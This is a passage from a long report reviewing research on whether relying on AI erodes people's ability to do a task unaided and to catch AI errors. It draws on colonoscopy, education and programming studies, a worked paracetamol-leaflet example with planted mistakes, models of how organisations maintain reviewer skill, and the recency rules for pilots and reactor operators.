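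The confidence interval for the experienced group runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning during the study could have hidden some loss, especially among the less experienced. Because the researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, they could not have seen a decline confined to smaller ones. If the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas, the two studies may not contradict each other.

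Pedersen and colleagues suggest instead that the harm may disappear once people stop using the AI, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have mostly ignored it, and so had little reason to become dependent on it.

The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), complicates the idea that harm occurs while people are still using AI. It followed doctors for three years at one centre, where half of the examination rooms had an AI system and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it. They tracked performance with a running score that rises or falls with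 each result. Detection without AI improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived, and did not change significantly among the others.

Like the Polish doctors, these doctors alternated between working with and without AI, yet they showed no decline. But people can improve for many other reasons over three years, so the AI could have slowed their progress without anyone noticing. The two follow-ups do not confirm the Polish result, but neither is strong enough to rule it out.

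Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in those with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. Doctors are unlikely to need AI to see growths that large, so the patients examined without it may have had more cancers. If Henry and East are right, the AI impairs doctors' attention while it is on, which is different from eroding their skill.

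### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the whole decline among the Polish endoscopists, lack of practice could explain little of it. They did 795 examinations without AI in the earlier period and 648 in the later one, a drop of less than a fifth. Examinations with AI also gave them practice at moving the camera and looking at the bowel. By contrast, Bainbridge was writing about operators who had almost stopped doing the work, and the accountants had gone without practice for a decade. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

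Budzyń and colleagues think that relying on AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to forgetting. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when an AI was marking polyps. Someone used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a polyp may search less of the screen, and could keep doing so when the AI is off. The Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, so they were not counting on it then to catch what they missed, but the habit could still have carried over.

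In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less worrying interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The benefit is like that of freeing memory, except that it frees attention, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

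Doctors' adenoma detection rate could be lower because they see less, look for less time, or leave more doubtful growths alone. We can't tell from the rate which explanation is right. It resembles a catch rate, but nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, and there is no false-alarm rate to go with it.

How quickly doctors' results recover could help distinguish lost skill from lower effort. Doctors who have only become less careful should recover almost as soon as they know the AI is gone for good and start searching properly again, while doctors who have lost skill should do badly at first and improve with practice. Pedersen and colleagues compared whole phases, most with about 100 or more examinations per doctor, so a doctor who had lost some skill could have relearned it during the last phase. Comparing the first 20 examinations after the AI's removal with the last 20 would be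 more informative, but it would require many more doctors because each has only five or six successes in 20 examinations.

A reminder, a lighter workload or a second reader may be enough to get practitioners to put effort into checking again, but those whose skills have faded need practice. These studies did not estimate how much.

### Finding polyps and finding mistakes

The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors did the job without AI, not whether they could catch an AI's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, argues that safe oversight depends on this unaided competence, but acknowledges that no study has directly shown a loss of skill in that profession. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

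Catching an AI's omissions takes nearly the same skill as working without it, because a doctor can catch a polyp that the AI failed to mark only by finding it independently. Suppose an AI finds 90% of polyps and a doctor finds 75% of the rest. Together they miss 2.5%. If the doctor's share drops to 60%, they miss 4%, so missed polyps rise by more than half. That is still far below the 25% that the doctor missed when working alone at the original 75% rate. Losing unaided skill can thus make a doctor worse at checking the AI while patients remain better off than they were without it, as long as the AI keeps working.

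When the AI falsely marks a harmless fold, the doctor has to judge whether the marked spot is a polyp rather than search for one. Doctors who use AI get plenty of practice at this judgment, and could get better at it while getting worse at searching. A detection rate measured with the AI switched off would show only the decline in searching.

The same division applies to written work. If AI drafts every leaflet, a pharmacist no longer decides what a leaflet should contain, and may become worse at noticing a missing warning. But the pharmacist still reads dose limits all day, which should keep the correct figures familiar if they read attentively. Bainbridge's operators copied numbers into a log every shift and still did not learn to notice wrong ones.

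## Whether people who learn with AI acquire the knowledge to check it

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before they started using AI, but a trainee pharmacist who starts work next year may have to approve AI-written leaflets from the first week. If the trainee never learns to sense when a dose looks high, this may not cause harm for years, because experienced colleagues can catch the mistakes until those colleagues retire.

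*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using existing expertise from forming new expertise. The distinction applies to a person in a particular field, so a pharmacist with twenty years' experience becomes a learner again when a new class of drugs comes out. Fan also argues that AI companies' usage data, which cover millions of conversations, can't show whether anyone is learning, because the data record what people produce with the AI and not what those people can later do without it.

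Psychologists call the first of these performance and the second learning, meaning improvement that lasts after a delay and a change of conditions. One can improve while the other declines. An AI system that supplies the answers makes practice go very smoothly, but practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning, such as when someone tries to recall a dose before looking it up.

### Practice scores and exam scores

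In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that gave students the answer if they asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

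Students with a textbook but no AI scored 28% in practice and 32% on the exam. The researchers estimate that GPT Base raised the practice score to 42%, a 48% improvement, and that GPT Tutor raised it to 65%, a 127% improvement. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 27%, which was 17% worse than the students without AI, while the GPT Tutor students scored 32%. The margins of error are wide, so the true loss from GPT Base could be anywhere between about 3% and 30%, and GPT Tutor could have made students up to 9% worse or 7% better. The GPT Tutor students showed no sign of having learned more than the students without AI, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice.

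GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways that could have protected students: it withheld solutions, and it had access to the correct ones. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tries to separate the two effects. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to those it often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this. The chat records show that students mostly just asked for the answer, so they probably learned less because they had skipped the practice.

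GPT Base was often wrong, and its errors lowered students' practice scores. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. High school students know enough arithmetic to catch many such errors, so they had probably copied the answers without following the working. This supports the view that attention matters more than knowledge, at least for errors of this kind.

The students misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed said that learning with AI was shallower, and one expected never to program as well as people who grew up without it. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation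 less often when they used AI. These accounts describe changed habits, but like the students, the developers and engineers may misjudge how those habits affect their skill.

Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest that the gap between practice and learning also exists outside experiments. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that researchers compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to enter. According to Fan, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve. Their later results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

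### Learning to find faults in code

The experiment closest to error detection is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs: a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request.

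Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. Some questions tested concepts, some asked what a piece of code would do, and debugging questions asked people to find and diagnose a fault. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because a web search or an AI query can easily correct syntax errors. The quiz therefore tested understanding more than recall.

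The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores appeared at every level of experience, including among people with seven or more years of programming, which fits Fan's point that experts become learners again when the material is new.

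The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups had read plenty of code during the task, but those without AI had made more mistakes and fixed them on their own. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Ten of the 12 people who finished both programs without an error had used AI.

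The common mistake of leaving out the word "await" shows how this could work. Some Trio functions run only if the programmer puts that word in front of them, and Python otherwise prints a warning that the function was never awaited. Programmers who made the mistake had to work out what the warning meant, and the quiz later covered that problem. People whose assistant had put the word in the right place read correct code and never saw the warning, so they had no experience of what happens when the code is wrong.

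This complicates the suggestion from the tissue-sample experiment that learning what normal examples look like is the best preparation for finding abnormal ones. For code, at least, knowing what correct examples look like may not be enough. But the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and they split only 14 questions among three types. The debugging result therefore rests on few questions and needs repeating.

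Debugging questions also differ from a review because people already know they are looking for a bug. The questions tested investigation and judgement, but not the first step of checking, which is becoming suspicious without being prompted. The results include no false-alarm rate, and the faults were in code prepared for the quiz, not in the assistant's own work.

Programming is also unusual because running the code immediately reveals many mistakes. Trainee pharmacists who draft leaflets without AI get no such feedback, so they would learn to detect errors only if someone corrected their drafts.

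### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
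| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find faults or confirm that the code was right | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how they entered the code.

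The last row is the most worrying for future reviewers. The people in it had the AI do the checking, and they were the slowest and did worst on the quiz. A trainee who asks a chatbot whether a leaflet is correct, and asks again after each change, is working in much the same way.

However, people chose how they worked. Programmers who were already struggling would naturally ask for more help with faults, so their difficulties may have caused the pattern rather than resulted from it. The top score comes from only two people. According to Anthropic's summary, the analysis does not show that any pattern caused better or worse learning.

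### Giving up sooner

Checking also takes persistence, because the first search often fails to settle a doubt. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, which people could skip without penalty. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

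| Experiment | Solved without help, after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result overstates the harm because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with easy problems before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

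A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had practised more that day, and those who had lost access to it may have been less willing to try. The group that lost access skipped more problems, but even if they could have solved all the extra ones, skipping would explain only about half of each gap between the groups. Nobody's pay depended on right answers, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

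In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The people who had AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it, although neither group had received any help. Different kinds of people evidently chose to use the AI differently, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. Differences between the people may also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

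### Charging for help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how much people relied on AI by charging for it. Their 124 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone before and after a 20-minute middle phase. In that phase, one group had no AI, while the other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object. Each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money.

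The randomized comparison gives only weak evidence that cheap help reduced learning. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if AI help displaced practice, but even if cheap help did no harm, chance would produce a gap as large as that between the no-AI and cheap-help groups nearly one time in ten. In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI. This difference in speed was clearer than the difference in improvement.

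The paper's main conclusion is based on a correlation. People who spent a larger share of the middle phase working on their own before asking for help improved more, even after controlling for initial ability. The number of requests did not predict improvement. This suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn, provided they try first. But people chose how long to try, and those who persisted may have been more motivated to learn. The estimated correlation is also barely distinguishable from zero.

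### Learning that lasted

Some people keep what they learn with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. With the AI, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

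When software failures occasionally cut off the AI's suggestions, workers remained more productive than they had been before the AI arrived. The gains were largest among people who had used the AI for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Shen and Tamkin saw almost the reverse, with the people who relied most heavily on the AI learning least.

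Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, calls the evidence from outages suggestive, since it comes from one company and the researchers did not randomly choose who lost access to the AI. Solving customers' problems quickly is also different from noticing that a suggested reply is wrong.

A randomised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found lasting gains. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. On later tests without AI, those who had used it scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above about 60% of the others, and the benefit persisted a week later. Fan, who summarises the study, adds that the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those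 who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it, but again the students had chosen how to use it.

Smaller studies had similar results when the AI's role was to teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for people who got no help. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students produced better work with a chatbot built for their course. They also scored 1.7 instead of 1.5 out of 2 on a delayed test, though chance could explain that difference. However, Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points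 lower than those who had studied traditionally.

### What the AI took over

Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains why the support workers learned and the Turkish students didn't. A worker who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use what they learn in the next conversation, while a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback.

The essay experiment points to another explanation, that people lose practice only in the part of the work the AI does for them. The Turkish exam tested problem-solving, which GPT Base had done for the students. The undergraduates were tested on the topic of their essay. The AI had done some of the writing, and they used part of the time they saved to look for information. The support workers still conducted every conversation themselves, with examples of good replies in front of them. Learners did the most themselves in an experiment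 with 968 people that Fan describes. They practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and most of the skills measured improved by nearly one standard deviation.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies also differ in subject, AI quality, and length, which ranges from 15 minutes to months. Fan counts three experiments, including the one in Turkey, that randomly varied the kind of help people received, and none that controlled how much of the thinking people did themselves.

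If the explanation is right, trainees can learn to check drafts even when AI writes all of them, as long as they do the checking themselves. A trainee gets practice at finding errors by comparing every dose in an AI-written leaflet with the formulary, but not by asking another AI to compare them.

### Finding the AI's mistakes

Few of these studies gave learners AI mistakes to find. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues made sure that their AI was always right during practice. The essay experiment tested knowledge of a topic, and the call-centre study measured productivity. Students using GPT Base saw many wrong answers, but only during practice, and the researchers inferred from the students' scores that they had copied those answers. In the earlier study of an unreliable chatbot, by Li and colleagues, learners had trouble detecting its errors. But that study compared chatbots with and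 without mistakes, so it can't show whether people who had learned without a chatbot would have caught more of them.

Knowledge test scores can't fill this gap. People who learn with AI may know less about the subject but more about how AI systems go wrong, much as frequent ChatGPT users were far better at recognising AI-written text. They may also have learned to expect correct answers, especially if the system they trained with rarely made mistakes. Two trainees with the same pharmacology exam score could therefore differ in how often they question an answer of "5 g".

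## How much knowledge is enough, and how to test that it lasts

An employer deciding whether to let a trainee approve leaflets alone needs to know which mistakes the trainee must catch, because someone can know enough to spot one error but far too little to spot another in the next line.

### One medication note, five errors

Suppose an AI system writes a note for a 70 kg adult who has a cold, is otherwise healthy, and already takes a cold remedy from the supermarket. A correct note could have four lines:

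- Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart.
- This comes to 4 g a day. The maximum for adults is 4 g a day.
- Your cold remedy also contains paracetamol, so do not take both.
- Source: NHS, Paracetamol for adults.

The doses agree with the NHS page *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026. It allows one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets (4 g) in 24 hours.

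The table covers five mistakes the AI could make, one at a time, because a reader could spot the contradiction if a note gave the maximum as 40 g in one line and 5 g in another.

| Mistake in the note | What could arouse suspicion | What settles it | What suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is 40 g | Eighty tablets a day is absurd | Any dosing reference | Rough magnitude |
| The maximum is 5 g | Remembering 4 g, or a feeling that "5 g" looks unfamiliar | The official limit | Exact recall, or a rule to look up every limit |
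| The source is a guideline that does not exist | Knowing that AI systems invent sources | A search of the issuing body's website | Lookup |
| The daily total is 3 g | Nothing, unless the reader multiplies | 2 × 500 mg × 4 = 4 g | Arithmetic |
| The line about the cold remedy is missing | Knowing that cold remedies often contain paracetamol | The remedy's list of ingredients | Structural knowledge, or a checklist question about other medicines |

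This analysis uses an invented case rather than an experiment, so it shows what could expose each error but not how often reviewers would catch it.

The 5 g limit is harder to look up than it sounds. The NHS page gives the limit as a number of tablets, so the reviewer has to convert it to grams. A hasty reviewer might read only that an adult can take two tablets with four hours between doses, work out that this allows six doses and 6 g a day, and conclude that 5 g is cautious. A leaflet from NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the maximum as 4,000 mg. But its review date passed in March 2026, and the reviewer has to read the small print to learn that it stays valid until the next version comes out.

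Knowing the limit by heart could even make the wrong total harder to notice. A pharmacist who sees 3 g knows it is below the 4 g limit and has no reason to recheck the total. A nurse who reads the note later might think the patient can have another 1 g.

Memory is also almost no help in catching the invented guideline, because a reviewer would have to remember every existing guideline to be sure it was invented. If the search finds a guideline, the reviewer still has to open it to see whether it supports the note.

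The missing warning is the only one of the five that requires knowing how medicines relate to each other. If the remedy contains 1 g of paracetamol a dose and the patient takes it as often as the tablets, they will take 8 g a day, although every sentence in the note is true. The reviewer needs to know only that some brands contain paracetamol, not which ones.

Catching other errors takes two kinds of knowledge. The NHS page lists two strengths of liquid paracetamol for adults, 250 mg and 500 mg per 5 ml. "Take 20 ml four times a day" is the full adult dose of the weaker liquid, but with the stronger one it amounts to 8 g a day, twice the full dose. To catch this, a reviewer has to know that there are two strengths and calculate the dose.

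A pharmacist who remembers all the relevant facts but looks nothing up and does no calculations could catch the 40 g limit, the 5 g limit and the missing warning. A clerk with no medical training who looks up every limit and source and repeats every calculation could catch everything except the missing warning. Adding one question to the clerk's checklist would cover the warning too, but the clerk would still miss any error the checklist didn't cover.

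### How exact a memory has to be

How precisely reviewers need to remember a number depends on how many errors the employer will tolerate. Suppose the employer wants them to catch 90% of wrong limits while flagging no more than 5% of correct ones. The z-scores for those rates are 1.28 and −1.64, so reviewers need a d′ (the difference between the two) of about 2.9.

The earlier formula for remembered dose limits then shows how precisely a reviewer must remember the limit. To catch an incorrect limit of 40 g this reliably from memory alone, a reviewer's typical error can be as large as a factor of 2.2. To catch an incorrect limit of 5 g, it can be no more than about 8%, or 0.3 g.

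AI checkers also have more trouble with plausible numbers. For *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in figures that an AI had extracted from company filings, then asked several models to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings. Each model caught between 71% and 98% of the altered percentages, but only between 49% and 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar explain that many of the altered percentages were obviously implausible, whereas the altered dollar amounts could easily have been right. They had changed the dollar amounts by 15–40%, a range that includes the 25% increase from 4 g to 5 g.

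A simple program that checked the numbers against the correct figures caught 92% of all the errors, while GPT-4o caught 72%. After three more AI agents had turned the figures into a finished report, GPT-4o caught only 51%. If people also miss more errors in a finished report, a pharmacist should check the limits before the AI writes a leaflet based on them.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

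Software can also do the lookups and sums, but reviewers who leave these to it may lose the ability to do them without it. Gan and Gan modelled mathematically how much skill an organisation would choose to keep in that situation.

In the model, people and an automated checker look for one kind of error. The people's skill shrinks by 15% each period unless practice or training renews it, and both cost money. The checker occasionally fails, and the organisation knows when it has. Each period, the organisation pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its long-run costs, including all the harm from missed errors.

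Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
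| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly every error while it works, but just over one in five when the checker fails. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%.

These figures are outputs of a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length.

This result follows because the model adds the contributions from each source of evidence to get d′ squared. In the organisation with the weakest checker, the baseline that anyone could contribute is 0.25, the reviewers' trained skill adds 5.12 and the checker adds 2.25. The total is 7.62, so d′ is 2.76. Without the checker, the total falls to 5.37 and d′ to 2.32.

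Skill is valuable to that organisation even on ordinary days. By the model's formula, it would catch only 47% of errors if its reviewers had no trained skill, compared with 87% with their skill. With the best checker, which contributes 16, the same amount of skill would raise the catch rate only from 99.1% to 99.9%, so paying for that skill makes little sense until the checker fails.

In the model, the organisation with the better checker misses 8.8% of errors over a long history of working and failed periods, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. A manager who looked only at the overall miss rate would be right to prefer the better checker, but would not see how much worse the organisation does during failures.

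An organisation can also require its reviewers to always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided. In the illustration, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15%. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its mistakes has less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, its reviewers would catch 23% of errors when the checker failed, instead of 50%.

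The model depends heavily on the assumption that skill and the checker can replace each other. If interpreting the checker's reports takes expertise, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. The model also leaves out failures that nobody notices. For example, an organisation would not know that it needed to start retraining if it was unaware that its dose-checking software had stopped covering new drugs.

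### Catching more by flagging more

When the checker fails, reviewers can immediately catch more errors by lowering their threshold for flagging. The catch rates in the table all assume a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the organisation with the best checker, reviewers catch 21.5% of errors during a failure, which gives a d′ of about 0.86 (z(0.215) − z(0.05) = −0.789 + 1.645).

If they flag 20% of correct outputs instead, the z of the false-alarm rate is −0.842. The z of the catch rate is 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014, which gives a catch rate of 50.6%. This is more than double the earlier rate at the same d′, but they now raise 190 false alarms for every 950 correct notes instead of about 48.

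This could be a sensible emergency measure for a pharmacy that can spare the time, but it works less well as a substitute for skill when the target is strict. To catch 99% of errors without a checker, even with a false-alarm rate of 20%, reviewers would need about four times as much trained skill as the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps.

### Skill that lasts until training takes effect

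The table assumes that training started in one period helps by the next. In many professions training takes longer to help, so reviewers need enough skill at the start to manage until it does.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with simple arithmetic. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet the target, they lose 10% in each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. If they begin with exactly 1, they have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729, and so fall short from the second period onwards. To have 1 left in the fourth period, after three losses, they have to begin with

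1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The organisation therefore needs 37% more skill than the target requires. If training took eight periods, the organisation would need more than twice the skill the target requires (1 ÷ 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.09). It needs less if trained colleagues are due to arrive, or if checking without the software keeps people in practice.

The 10% loss and the four periods are invented, like the inputs to the larger model. A pharmacy would have to measure how fast its own pharmacists' checking ability fades, and the colonoscopy studies show how hard that is. The skill level is measured in squared d′ above what an untrained person could manage, not in staff or remembered facts, so hiring 37% more reviewers would not necessarily meet the requirement.

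### Measuring ability with planted errors

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' ability by planting errors in material that experts have verified. The test that Gan and Gan propose could work as follows in a pharmacy:

1. Choose a kind of error, such as a dose limit that is slightly too high, and decide what reviewers would still be able to consult if the checking software failed.
2. Plant the error in some of the verified notes and leave the others correct.
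3. Have the pharmacists review all the notes without the software. Count the errors they catch and the correct notes they flag.
4. Calculate d′ and compare it with the d′ that the target requires.
5. Repeat the test some months later with new notes, and record how much unaided checking each pharmacist did in between.

Giving the same notes to people without training in the task would show what the training adds. Untrained people might be almost as good as pharmacists at catching totals that don't add up, but much worse at noticing missing warnings.

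The test needs many notes. With 100 wrong notes and 100 correct ones, the standard error is 0.25, as mentioned earlier, and most of it comes from the correct notes. A pharmacist with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag only about five of the correct notes, and one flag more or less changes d′ by about 0.1. Using 400 correct notes reduces the standard error to 0.16.

A test with 100 wrong notes and 100 correct ones can show whether reviewers are anywhere near a demanding target. In the organisation with the intermediate checker, reviewers' unaided d′ squared is 2.71, with a standard error of about 0.8, whereas catching 90% of errors would require 8.56. But the test can't detect gradual decline, because one period without practice would lower d′ squared by only 0.37. For a loss of that size to be twice its standard error, each test would need roughly 3,700 wrong notes and as many correct ones.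 The organisation could instead average the results of nearly 40 reviewers who each check 100 wrong notes and 100 correct ones, if they all lose skill at a similar rate.

A pharmacy that wanted to test for all five mistakes in the paracetamol note would need a set of planted errors for each. It could use the same correct notes for all five if reviewers had to say what they thought was wrong. With 100 notes for each mistake and 400 correct ones, each pharmacist would have 900 notes to check, which would take 45 hours at three minutes per note. Most employers would have to limit the test to the most harmful errors.

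Planting a few errors in routine work would give a better idea of what reviewers normally catch than a test full of errors. But if one note in 20 had a planted error, a reviewer would have to check 2,000 notes to see 100 planted errors.

Testing the same people with the software switched on can reveal deference. If people and software contribute independent evidence and people use all of it, their combined squared d′ should equal the sum of their separate squared d′ values. For the organisation with the intermediate checker, that is 2.71 + 6.25, or 8.96. A clearly lower result would mean either that the evidence overlaps or that people aren't using all of it, perhaps because they defer to the software. The test alone can't show which. The result will also be lower if the software reports only "pass" or "fail", because people can't see how strong its evidence is.

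### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power had to deal with workers losing practice long before generative AI existed. US regulators of both industries require a minimum amount of recent practice.

Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They can do these in an approved simulator. Flying magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* adds that a pilot who has fallen short must requalify under the supervision of a check airman, an experienced pilot who tests others. The session includes an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument landing in the poorest visibility allowed. (GA stands for general aviation, which includes most private flying.)

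Three landings maintain only some of the skills a pilot needs, since the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had more trouble recognising failed instruments than handling the aircraft. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. But according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

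The rules for nuclear reactor operators come closer to testing whether people can detect faults. Under the eCFR, a licensed operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the role.

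Operators also take an annual operating test and a written examination as part of a requalification programme of up to two years. The operating test includes explaining what instrument readings mean. The written examination covers reactor theory, the plant's systems and emergency procedures, so reading the controls correctly is not enough to keep the licence.

Each year, operators practise responding to events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, often on a simulator. Every two years, they practise responding to others, including a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. These two are probably the closest equivalents to an AI system's mistake.

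These requirements may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the rules on operators' licences among those under revision. In September 2026, the commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the plan includes more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but does not mention the minimum number of shifts or the annual test. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

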